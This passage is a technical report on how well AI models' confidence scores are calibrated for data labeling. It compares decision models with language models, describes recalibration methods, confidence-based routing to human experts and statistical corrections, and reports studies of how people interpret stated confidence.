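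In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) found that four older models made inconsistent and poorly calibrated predictions when rating the clarifying questions a search engine asks. They averaged the models' verbalized confidence and treated a wide spread between the confidence scores as a sign of uncertainty. This measure can miss disagreement about the labels, because four models could each give a different label with 90% confidence and show no spread.

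Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, describe a system that classifies sentences from company reports as environmental, social, governance or irrelevant. Three inexpensive models label each sentence and state their confidence, and the system accepts a label if all three agree and their confidence is high enough. Lee and Kim tested it on 6,000 Korean sentences that experts had already labeled.

| Labels included | Accuracy | ECE |
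|---|---|---|
| All labels from one model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 80.3% | 0.094 |
| Labels on which all three models agree | 87.1% | 0.037 |
| Labels on which all three agree, with confidence of 0.9 or more | 95.3% | 0.011 |

The ECE falls sharply down the table, but the lower rows leave out the difficult sentences. If the calibration error in the first two rows is all overconfidence, average confidence was about 90% in the first and 91% in the second, so the ECE fell mainly because the remaining labels were more accurate. That is useful to an agency deciding what to accept, but it doesn't make the scores on the disputed sentences more reliable.

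In the full system, the strictest settings accepted only 42% of the sentences. For the rest, the models argued for their answers and a stronger model chose between them. Accuracy on all 6,000 sentences was 82.7%, compared with 80.2% for combining the three models' answers without these steps.

### Models trained to return probabilities

Jev belongs to a new class called decision models. The user supplies a text, a question and a list of allowed labels, and the model returns a choice, a probability for every label and a confidence score. It can't return a label that isn't on the list. If the model labels a letter "billing", the user can still see the probability it assigned to "gas leak". Verbalized confidence in the chosen label doesn't provide that information.

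One way to train such a model is with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives the lowest average penalty for stating the true probability. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of letter. If it states a confidence of q, its average penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is 0.21 at 70%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.27 at 95%, so training pushes the stated confidence towards 70%. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, it would average 0.42 at 70% but only 0.30 at 100%, and training would teach the model to claim certainty.

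Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earned a high reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that it can therefore adjust only the confidence values the model produces during training. If a model nearly always writes 90% or 95%, training rarely reinforces 40%, even when 40% would earn more. The paper proposes first training the model on examples with a wider range of confidence scores.

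Training a model with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good calibration on data unlike the training data. Laya was trained this way, but in Ibrahim and Zaki's tests its median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.275, worse than most of the language models. Part of the problem was how Laya defines its confidence score, because the probability of its chosen label had a lower median ECE of 0.193. Von, another open decision model, reports the gap between its two highest probabilities as its confidence. That gap had an ECE of 0.301, compared with 0.081 for the highest probability alone. Anyone setting a confidence threshold therefore needs to know which quantity the software returns.

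The wording of the question can also affect calibration. *Typed Decision Models* describes one workload on which Jev was much better calibrated when asked for the probability of each option separately than when asked to choose among them.

TypeSafe, Jev's developer, calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but according to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) it has published neither a formal objective nor any calibration metrics, so it isn't clear whether the method uses a proper scoring rule. An independent developer trained a small open model on one interpretation of the method, in which the reward is the outcome (1 if the chosen label is right, 0 if it is wrong) minus the probability the model gave that label. If the model gives 90% to labels that are right 70% of the time, the average reward is negative and training lowers the probability. In Ibrahim and Zaki's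 tests, this model's median ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.144 for the same model without the training.

### Correcting the scores after training

Recalibration changes a model's scores without changing the model itself. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017, divides every logit by the same number, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the letter's logits of 5, 2 and 0 become 2.5, 1 and 0.

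| Topic | Original probability | Probability with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 94.6% | 76.6% |
| Delivery | 4.7% | 17.1% |
| Gas leak | 0.6% | 6.3% |

To find T, the agency takes letters that the model didn't see in training and chooses the value that makes their reference labels most probable. A value above 1 means the model was overconfident, and a value below 1 means it was underconfident.

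Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels for a given letter, so it can't correct a wrong label. If the letter in the example is really about a gas leak, the model still labels it "billing". But scaling may change who reads the letter. If the gas-safety team reads every letter with more than a 2% chance of reporting a leak, it will read this one only if the corrected score is used.

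For a model that gives only one number, the same correction divides the log-odds of its stated confidence by T. A score of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by 3.2, the value of T that Ibrahim and Zaki fitted for Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives 0.92, which is a confidence of 72%. A score above 50% stays above 50% however large T is, so this version can't fully correct a model that is right less than half the time.

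Platt scaling can shift all the scores down as well as compress them, because it fits two numbers instead of one. It multiplies the score by one number, adds the other and converts the result into a probability. John Platt developed it in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It groups neighboring scores so that accuracy never falls as the score rises, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do for reliability diagrams, and replaces each score with the accuracy of its group.

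More flexible calibration methods need more reference labels, because they can fit noise in a small sample. AnyJev uses 100 to 500 labels to fit a temperature. With that few, temperature or Platt scaling is probably safer than isotonic regression, which becomes more attractive with thousands of labels.

### Results on 18 labeling tasks

Ibrahim and Zaki ran the most direct comparison between a decision model's confidence and the verbalized confidence of language models. In September 2026, they gave the decision model, Jev, and 19 language models 7,977 items from 18 social science tasks, such as recognizing figurative language, spotting misinformation and rating empathy in peer-support conversations. The language models wrote a confidence from 0 to 100 next to each label. Ibrahim and Zaki used three tasks as a pilot and calculated each model's ECE on the other 15, which had at most 500 items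 each.

They had predicted that Jev would have a lower median ECE than every language model. It beat 16 of the 19, but three Claude models did better. The table shows the median ECE for Jev and nine of the language models. The last two columns come from a later analysis, in which Ibrahim and Zaki fitted a temperature for each model on the pilot tasks and applied it to the other 15 tasks.

| Model | Median ECE | With equal numbers of labels per bin | Fitted temperature | Median ECE after scaling |
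|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.089 | 1.6 | 0.086 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.123 | 1.4 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 1.4 | 0.090 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.154 | 2.7 | 0.121 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 0.209 | 2.1 | 0.132 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 0.202 | 3.4 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 0.236 | 3.2 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.233 | 3.8 | 0.127 |
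| Llama 4 Scout | 0.312 | 0.334 | 8.4 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.331 | 6.0 | 0.133 |

The Claude models' lead is less certain than it appears in the first column. The 95% intervals for Opus 5 (0.046 to 0.137) and Jev (0.108 to 0.233) overlap. When each bin holds the same number of labels, Sonnet 5 falls just behind Jev. Ibrahim and Zaki attribute this to the Claude models repeating a few round numbers. Opus 5 stays ahead however the labels are binned.

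Temperature scaling made more difference than the choice between a decision model and a language model. After scaling, all 19 language models had a lower median ECE than Jev's original scores, and 15 had a lower one than Jev's scaled scores. A low ECE after scaling doesn't make a score useful, though. Llama 4 Scout has the lowest figure in the last column, but its temperature of 8.4 moves every score between 80% and 99% to between 54% and 63%. Scaling left the ranking of its labels unchanged, and its original scores were among the least useful of the 19 models' scores for picking out accurate labels.

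The medians also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | ECE for Jev | ECE for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Indian English dialect | 0.063 | 0.272 |
| Figurative language | 0.039 | 0.066 |
| Misinformation | 0.108 | 0.035 |
| Emotion | 0.281 | 0.137 |
| Predicting whether a conversation will turn toxic | 0.302 | 0.073 |
| Empathy | 0.538 | 0.514 |

Jev had the lowest calibration error of any model on the dialect task, although Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to be unusually badly calibrated there. On the empathy task, Jev gave 78% of its labels a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38% of those were right, compared with 33% for guessing. All 19 language models failed in the same way, with ECEs between 0.48 and 0.64. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples had done well on this task in 2023, so the reference labels aren't random. The most likely explanation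 is that the instructions don't convey the standard behind the labels, so the models confidently apply a different one. The agency can't detect this kind of misunderstanding from a model's confidence.

Ibrahim and Zaki also list median Brier scores, 0.201 for Opus 5 and 0.539 for Jev, but these are almost certainly not comparable. Jev's score on the empathy task is 1.160, and a Brier score that compares one stated confidence with an outcome of 1 or 0 cannot exceed 1. The decision models' scores must be sums over all the labels, like Brom's, while the language models' appear to use only the stated confidence. With exactly two labels, the sum is twice the single-label score, so halving Jev's figure allows a rough comparison. After halving, Jev has 0.149 on misinformation, compared with 0.122 for Fable 5.1, and 0.359 on toxicity, compared with 0.240 for Opus 5. Jev therefore did worse on toxicity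 than a model that always stated 50% confidence, which would get 0.25.

Earlier studies found verbalized confidence to be systematically overconfident. Every language model tested here was still overconfident, with a fitted temperature above 1, but the error was now small for three of the models on most tasks, though still large for many others. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that verbalized confidence is poorly calibrated, or that a model built to return probabilities will be better calibrated.

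Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that developers may now reward accurate self-assessment in training, or that stronger models have less uncertainty to misstate. The second explanation is incomplete, because Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled more accurately than any Claude model on the median task but was much worse calibrated. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *ConfidenceBench*, which used the Brier score to test the verbalized confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence. Developers also change their training methods between versions, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

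For the politeness task, Ibrahim and Zaki also had five people's individual ratings of each request, so they could check whether models were less confident when people disagreed. None of the six models they examined showed this pattern. The correlations between confidence and disagreement were close to zero, and in the only statistically significant ones, confidence was slightly higher when people disagreed more.

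## Using confidence to decide which labels people check

In routing, software compares each label's confidence score with a threshold. Labels that reach the threshold go into the final dataset unchecked, and an expert reads the remaining letters and labels them herself. If she is careful, nearly all the errors in the final dataset are among the unchecked labels.

### Coverage and accuracy

Raising the threshold means accepting fewer labels, usually with higher accuracy. A coverage-accuracy curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for each threshold, the share of labels accepted and the share of accepted labels that are correct. The table gives three points on the curve for the 1,000 complaint letters from the start of this report.

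| Lowest score accepted, calibrated model | Lowest score accepted, overconfident model | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted labels | Errors in the final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 50% | 95.0% | 25 |
| 80% | 97% | 80% | 89.4% | 85 |
| 60% | 90% | 100% | 83.5% | 165 |

Both models have the same curve because they rank the letters in the same order. Calibration affects only where a given threshold falls on the curve. A 90% threshold accepts 500 letters from the calibrated model but all 1,000 from the overconfident one.

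Ibrahim and Zaki drew these curves for the social science tasks on which they compared Jev with 19 language models. Their preregistered standard was that, on the median task, Jev's labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 should cover at least 15% of items and be at least 85% accurate. Jev met the coverage requirement, with a median of 37.6%, but missed the accuracy requirement, with a median of 81.5%. The 95% interval for that accuracy runs from 69.1% to 89.7%, which includes the 85% target.

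The median matters less than the differences between tasks.

| Task | Accuracy of all Jev's labels | Coverage at 0.9 | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of Indian English dialect | 71.1% | 28.9% | 92.2% |
| Changes in a word's meaning | 68.6% | 22.4% | 90.9% |
| Politeness | 60.8% | 19.5% | 89.7% |
| Emotion | 49.4% | 45.0% | 70.5% |
| Predicting whether a conversation will turn toxic | 57.2% | 64.2% | 61.1% |
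| Empathy | 37.1% | 78.1% | 38.3% |

In the first three rows, only a minority of labels meet the threshold, and they are much more accurate than the rest. On toxicity and empathy, most labels meet it, and they are barely more accurate than the full set.

Routing can fail badly, as it did on the empathy task. The threshold would have accepted 389 of the 498 labels, about 240 of them wrong. Even if an expert had labeled the other 109 messages perfectly, only 52% of the final labels would have been right. Jev had labeled 85% of the messages as showing no empathic exploration of the other person's feelings, although only a third belonged in that category. A different threshold would not have helped much, because accuracy was about the same at every level of confidence.

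Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated the cost of having people label everything below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the final dataset for the median task would be 94.4% accurate. This would cost $31 per 1,000 items if people charged 5 cents a label and $625 if they charged a dollar, compared with about 3 cents for Jev alone. The accuracy figure assumes that human labels are always right, which is generous for a task like politeness, where the raters disagreed.

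### Sending uncertain items to a stronger model

A cheaper option is a cascade, in which uncertain items go to a stronger model instead of a person. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its confidence reached a threshold and otherwise used a second model's label. The table shows the results they highlight, as medians over 15 tasks.

| Second model | Jev's threshold | Accuracy of cascade | Accuracy of second model alone | Cost of cascade relative to second model |
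|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8 | 67.4% | 67.8% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 | 63.9% | 62.2% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 63.8% | 62.6% | 84% |

A cascade can beat its second model because the two models make different mistakes. In the dialect task, Jev was right and the best language model wrong on 106 of the 266 items, while the language model was right and Jev wrong on 40. The gains in the table are small, though, and may come partly from picking a favorable threshold, since Ibrahim and Zaki tried six.

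The savings depend on how much cheaper Jev is than the other model, because the user pays for Jev on every item. Jev cost $0.027 per 1,000 items, Gemma cost $0.055, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.856. With a threshold of 0.8, the Gemma cascade cost 13% more than using Gemma for everything.

A low score from one model doesn't mean that another will do better. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online retailer Wayfair that uses 11 rules to judge whether an image can be a product's main picture. A model can answer directly or reason first, which costs more. Direct answers were right on 68.0% of images and reasoned answers on 69.3%. Both were wrong on about 21% of images, so paying for reasoning on those would have been a waste.

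Lyu and colleagues used 6,550 human-labeled examples to train a small router that predicts whether the model's answer will be right with reasoning and whether it will be right without it. The system uses reasoning only when the predicted gain in accuracy justifies the cost, and sends an image to a person when both answers are likely to be wrong. The researchers compared this router with one that used only the model's reported confidence scores.

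| Router | Accuracy | Images sent to people | Reasoning cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| Trained router | 82.8% | 21.7% | 66.2% |

The accuracy figures are calculated as if every image a person reviewed was labeled correctly. On the images the system labeled alone, accuracy was about 78% with either router. The trained router therefore saved money without noticeably improving the automatic labels.

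### Fixed and fitted thresholds

How good the scores need to be depends on what the agency does with them.

| Design | What the score needs | Result of a poor score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, with scores taken at face value | Calibration | More errors, or more checks, than planned |
| Threshold fitted on labeled data | Mainly discrimination | More work for people |
| Statistical correction of the final result | Neither, though discrimination helps | A wider margin of error |

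An agency that sets its threshold at 0.9 because an error costs as much as ten checks is assuming that the scores are accurate, so it expects at least 90% of the accepted labels to be right. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, only three of the 19 language models reached 90% on the median task. With Claude Fable 5.1, 19% of the labels met the 0.9 threshold, and 95% of those were right. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% met it, and 74% of those were right.

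Gemini's scores were still about as useful for routing as Fable's. The area under the coverage-accuracy curve, which is higher when accepted labels are more accurate across the range of coverage, was 0.801 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.796 for Fable 5.1. The two models offer similar trade-offs between coverage and accuracy, but the same threshold corresponds to very different points on their curves. A user with some labeled data could find a suitable threshold for either model.

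The simplest way to fit a threshold is to take a sample with reference labels, calculate the error rate at each possible threshold, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps errors within the limit. This tends to be too optimistic, because a threshold can meet the limit in a small sample by luck. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, add a safety margin. Their method divides items between a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person, using two thresholds on an uncertainty score. The fast model labels the least uncertain items, the reasoning model takes the middle range, and a person labels the rest. HyPAC sets the thresholds in four steps:

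1. Draw a random sample of items, run both models on it, and have people label each item with a fixed probability, which was 90% in the experiments.
2. For each pair of thresholds on a grid, calculate the share of all items that would have ended up with a wrong label. Items that would have gone to a person count as right, and the calculation gives each labeled item extra weight to make up for the unlabeled ones.
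3. Add a margin for sampling error, equal to 1.645 standard errors if the user wants 95% certainty.
4. Among the pairs whose error rate plus margin is within the limit, choose the cheapest.

Suppose the agency has one model, one threshold, a limit of 5% and 400 letters that an expert has labeled. If a threshold would have let through 16 errors, the error rate is 4% and the margin is 1.6 points. The total of 5.6% is over the limit, so the agency can't use that threshold. A stricter threshold that would have let through 12 errors has a rate of 3% and a margin of 1.4 points. Its total is 4.4%, so the agency can use it.

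This procedure guarantees that in at least 95% of possible samples, the thresholds it chooses will have a true error rate of 5% or less. That rate is calculated over all items, including the ones people label, so if half of the items go to people, the automatic labels could be wrong 10% of the time without breaking the limit.

The scores don't have to be calibrated, because HyPAC doesn't assume that labels scored at 90% are right 90% of the time. But if the scores don't separate right labels from wrong ones well, experts have to label more, which raises the cost. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version with one model and one threshold on a set of logic puzzles. It saved 44% of the cost of having experts label everything when it used token probabilities as the score, but only 1% when it used verbalized confidence. Average error was below 5% with both scores, but verbalized confidence was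 so uninformative that experts had to do nearly all the labeling.

On a set of 500 math problems, the full method had an average error of 4.0% and saved 78.5% compared with using experts for everything. However, the reasoning model alone was 96% accurate, so using it for every problem would have met the error limit without any experts. The 78.5% saving also covers only the 200 test problems. Setting the thresholds required expert labels for about 270 of the other 300, which reduces the saving over all 500 problems to about 37%. This cost matters less in larger jobs. On 3,000 general-knowledge questions, including it reduces the saving from 49% to about 43%.

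The safety margin seems necessary. When Zeng and colleagues chose thresholds the same way but without a margin, errors exceeded the 5% limit.

HyPAC's guarantee assumes that the human labels are right and that the sample comes from the same distribution as the remaining items. Drawing the sample at random from the letters already in hand ensures this for those letters, but not for next month's letters if they are different. The proof also assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, although Zeng and colleagues say that the guarantee needs no assumptions about model quality. When two models are as close in accuracy as Wayfair's, the reasoning model could easily be less accurate at some levels.

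The proof also seems incomplete for two thresholds. It assumes the search runs tests in a fixed order, but HyPAC picks the cheapest pair from a grid, which gives many unsafe pairs a chance to pass by luck. The default margin is an approximation that improves with sample size, and in one experiment the error exceeded the limit slightly more often than the guarantee allows. Zeng and colleagues offer stricter margins that are valid for small samples but save less.

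They also tested one departure from the first assumption by setting thresholds on ordinary photographs and then labeling artificially brightened ones. Errors stayed below 5%, while the saving fell from 41% to 21% as the brightening increased. The classifiers presumably became less confident as they became less accurate, so more images went to people. A model that stays confident when it is wrong, as Jev did on the empathy task, wouldn't send more images to people.

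### When the labels feed into a statistic

Researchers often use labels to estimate an overall number, which may be wrong even when few of the labels are. Suppose an agency has 1,000 letters from the north and 1,000 from the south, and 30% of each region's letters are about billing. The model labels every southern letter correctly, but it wrongly labels 70 of the 700 northern letters on other subjects "billing", because northern writers mention invoices more often. Its labels are 96.5% accurate overall, but they put the share of letters about billing at 37% in the north and 30% in the south. That difference is statistically significant, even though the true shares are equal.

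Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025) measured how often label errors lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 13 million labels from 18 language models on 37 annotation tasks and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that UK Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one human labels supported.

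The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels. With GPT-4o, the tests found a difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4%. High accuracy reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. On one task, some labels had an F1 score (a common measure of label quality, with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

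These figures probably overstate the harm somewhat. The estimates from model labels and human labels differed significantly in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions. Many of the others may have been borderline results that fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones label more accurately. But the best language model in Ibrahim and Zaki's tests was still right on only about two-thirds of items on the median task, so the same problem could easily persist.

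Routing some labels to people doesn't prevent false findings. When Baumann and colleagues replaced some of the model's labels with human ones and analyzed the mixture, they still found false differences in 30% to 38% of cases, compared with the 5% that a significance test is supposed to allow. The unchecked labels keep whatever bias they had, and a large dataset makes the biased result look precise.

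In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) propose a correction called confidence-driven inference. The model labels every text and gives a confidence score for each label. People then label a random selection of the texts, with those the model is less confident about more likely to be chosen. The ideal probability of choosing a text is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on it. The method uses the human labels collected so far to predict this error from the confidence score, and updates the prediction after every 50 or 100 new human labels. Because it learns how confidence relates to error, it doesn't have to assume that the scores match the model's actual accuracy.

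To estimate the share of letters about billing, the formula is

estimate = (1/n) Σ [λMᵢ + (Hᵢ − λMᵢ) × sᵢ/πᵢ]

Mᵢ is 1 if the model labels letter i "billing" and 0 otherwise, and Hᵢ is the same for the human label. A person labels the letter with probability πᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the model's labels.

Suppose the model is confident about 800 letters and mislabels 4% of them, and is uncertain about 200 and mislabels 36%. The square roots of these error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so the expert should be three times as likely to check a letter in the uncertain group as one in the confident group. With a budget of 280 checks, the expert reads 160 letters from the confident group and 120 from the uncertain group. The model labeled 400 letters "billing" across both groups, and λ is 1.

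| Group | Letters checked | Wrongly labeled "billing" | Billing letters missed | Net excess | Letters each check represents | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 160 of 800 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | −25 |
| Uncertain | 120 of 200 | 27 | 15 | 12 | 1.67 | −20 |

The corrected count is 355 letters, or 35.5% instead of 40%. The correction doesn't identify which unchecked letters have the wrong label, so the method suits a report on complaint topics, but the gas-safety team can't use it to decide which letters to read.

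This correction works however biased the model is. Averaged over the random selection, sᵢ/πᵢ equals 1, so the two λMᵢ terms cancel and leave only the human label. If the confidence scores are poor, the expert checks less informative letters and the margin of error grows, but in large samples the estimate remains centered on the right value. The method also sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the model is useless, λ can be 0 and the model's labels drop out of the estimate.

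Gligorić and colleagues say that the result is therefore never less accurate than using human labels alone. But they compare the two estimates on the same selection of letters. If misleading scores lead to a bad selection, both estimates could be less accurate than one from letters chosen purely at random.

The researchers tested the method on five estimates from datasets about politeness, stance and media bias. One estimate was of how much hedging affects whether a request seems polite. In each of the three settings, the method needed over 25% fewer human labels for the same precision. Its confidence intervals contained the estimate from the full set of human labels about as often as they should, while intervals based only on the model's labels could be far from it. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy in all three settings, which favors the method.

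Baumann and colleagues tested the same correction on a much wider set of tasks. With as few as 100 human labels, it reduced the rate of false differences to the intended 5%. But corrections of this kind missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. This is partly an expected result of making the margin of error accurate, since the uncorrected analysis found more differences of every kind, both real and false. Still, with 1,000 human labels, analyzing those labels alone gave the best balance between false and missed differences. The gains that Gligorić and colleagues report may therefore depend on a good model with informative confidence scores.

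Baumann and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing items for people to label: at random, by lowest verbalized confidence, and by the predicted error that confidence-driven inference uses. For a fixed number of human labels, the selection method barely affected how often the conclusions were wrong. The models' confidence was not very well calibrated, and sending people the hardest items does little to correct bias in labels given with high confidence.

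Checking only the least confident labels also rules out these corrections, which require every item to have a known, nonzero chance of being checked. An agency that routes letters by confidence can fix this by having the expert also read a random sample of the letters whose labels were accepted without review. On the empathy task, a random check of 50 accepted labels would have found about 31 errors.

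## How people interpret a stated confidence

A calibrated score helps a person only if she takes it as the chance that the label is right. But an expert who sees a letter labeled "billing, 80%" might think that 80% of the letter is about billing, or that the software has already checked the label.

The meaning of a confidence percentage isn't obvious to users. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular users of AI and showed them chatbot answers with confidence indicators such as "85%". Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence meant the system had double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between readings during their interview. We can't tell how common each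 reading is from eight people, three of them under 18.

### Learning what a score is worth

People can also learn what a confidence score means by seeing how often answers with that score are right. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 trials, a participant watched moving colored dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, along with its confidence. The participant judged whether the AI was correct and immediately got feedback on that judgment. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four versions of its scores.

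| Version of the scores | Best rule for judging the AI correct | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Score above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Score below 50% can still be right; accept above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI misled people at first. They judged 62% of its wrong answers to be correct in the early trials, but only 19% in the last ones. The reversed scores were much harder to use. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants who saw them had 60% accuracy or lower, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. These people had mostly stopped using the score instead of learning to read it in reverse.

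Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a linear-in-log-odds model:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The number b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers a person's expectation at every score, and w is sensitivity, or how much that expectation changes when the score does. Someone who takes every score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. The model is Platt scaling applied to log-odds, so in effect it describes people recalibrating the AI's scores in their heads.

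On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A stated confidence of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, so the perceived log-odds were 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.41 = 0.88, or 71%. By the last trial, participants with the overconfident AI had b = −1.9 and w of about 2.8, so the perceived log-odds for the same stated 60% were −1.9 + 2.8 × 0.41 = −0.75, or 32%.

That is still too high, because the distributions used to generate the scores imply that the overconfident AI was right on only about 1% of the answers it scored at 60%. Part of the gap may come from the model used to infer people's beliefs, in which someone who expects 32% answers "correct" 32% of the time. Any inconsistency in her choices is therefore counted as part of her belief.

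After each trial, the model changes baseline trust (b) and sensitivity (w) in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus her expectation. Suppose a new participant sees the overconfident AI give a wrong answer with 80% confidence. She had put the chance that it was right at 83%, so her surprise is −0.83. The estimated learning rate for baseline trust after such an error is 0.46, so b falls by 0.38, to 0.22. Her sensitivity barely changes. This single error therefore makes her more doubtful of every score, and her expectation falls from 83% to 75% when the AI states 80% confidence and from 71% to 62% when it states 60%.

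The "standard" scores were centered on 50% but not calibrated. The AI was right on about 96% of the answers it scored at 60% and about 4% of those it scored at 40%, so its scores were far too close to 50%. The experiment shows that people can adjust to a consistent distortion, but not whether they do as well as people who get calibrated scores, because no group received them.

The task was also easier than most labeling, since an ideal judge who knew how the scores worked could have been right 97% of the time. Among the complaint letters that the calibrated model scores at 60%, 120 labels are right and 80 are wrong, so any one outcome is weak evidence of what the score means, and people would presumably learn its meaning more slowly.

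Annotators rarely get immediate feedback in real work, because an agency that already had the reference label would not need them. Without feedback, people mostly fail to notice that scores are miscalibrated. An agency could have annotators practice on a few dozen letters with reference labels, but using those letters to correct the scores directly seems better, because it helps every annotator, including those who would not have learned from practice.

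### After confidently wrong answers

The distortions in Li and Steyvers's experiment stayed the same for all 50 trials. A real model may have good scores on one batch of items and terrible ones on the next, as Jev did on dialect and empathy. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how people react to a short run of bad scores.

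Participants saw 60 questions with fictional premises, so they couldn't know the answers. For each question, they saw an AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the outcome. One group saw ordinary scores throughout. Another saw ten ordinary scores, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary scores. The first group bet about 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly, while the second bet about 5 cents and judged 78% correctly.

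A third group saw five correct answers given with low confidence. This reduced their bets much less than confidently wrong answers did, but cost them almost as much money. After those five answers, they earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for people who had seen confidently wrong answers and 5.2 for people who had seen neither.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

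| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Total earned after the bad run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | $1.18 |

The figures are noisy, and the drop in bets after a single error was not statistically significant. Late in the game, people who had seen five errors could again use the scores to judge the AI almost as well as people who had seen no bad run, but they still bet 1.5 cents less.

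In the study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, a participant could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong, so the bet measures how sure she was of her own reading of the score. It isn't quite a measure of trust in the AI, which is how the paper treats it. It's also unclear whether the lower bets were a mistake. In hindsight, participants would have earned more by betting more, because every answer with an ordinary score above 55% was right and every one below 45% was wrong. But they couldn't have known that the bad run was over, and in labeling, a cluster of confident errors often means that more will follow.

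Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. When the confidently wrong answers were all about math or all about trivia, participants bet less on both kinds, averaging 5.0 cents on the affected kind and 5.4 cents on the other. An annotator who has just seen a model score empathy badly may therefore doubt its dialect scores, even though those are much better.

### Percentages, words and highlighted parts

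The way software displays confidence seems to have only a small effect on people who see it once. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, math or medicine. The answer came with a percentage (85% or 30%), a label of high or low confidence, sources, or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed people's first impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. Most of the eight people interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because they weren't told where the numbers came from.

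Confidence is also commonly expressed in words instead of numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes earlier psychological research as finding that verbal expressions feel more natural, while numbers are more precise and usually less ambiguous. People also differ widely in what they mean by a phrase such as "very confident". This is a serious drawback for an annotator who should accept labels above 90% confidence, because she can't tell whether "fairly sure" meets that threshold.

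An AI's wording can strongly affect whether people accept its suggestions. Poelitz and colleagues, whose puzzle test compared token probabilities with written estimates, also showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle. Each person judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and chose whether to accept its move. Most couldn't see the piece and had to rely on the AI's message alone.

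| What the message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original words | 79% | 78% |
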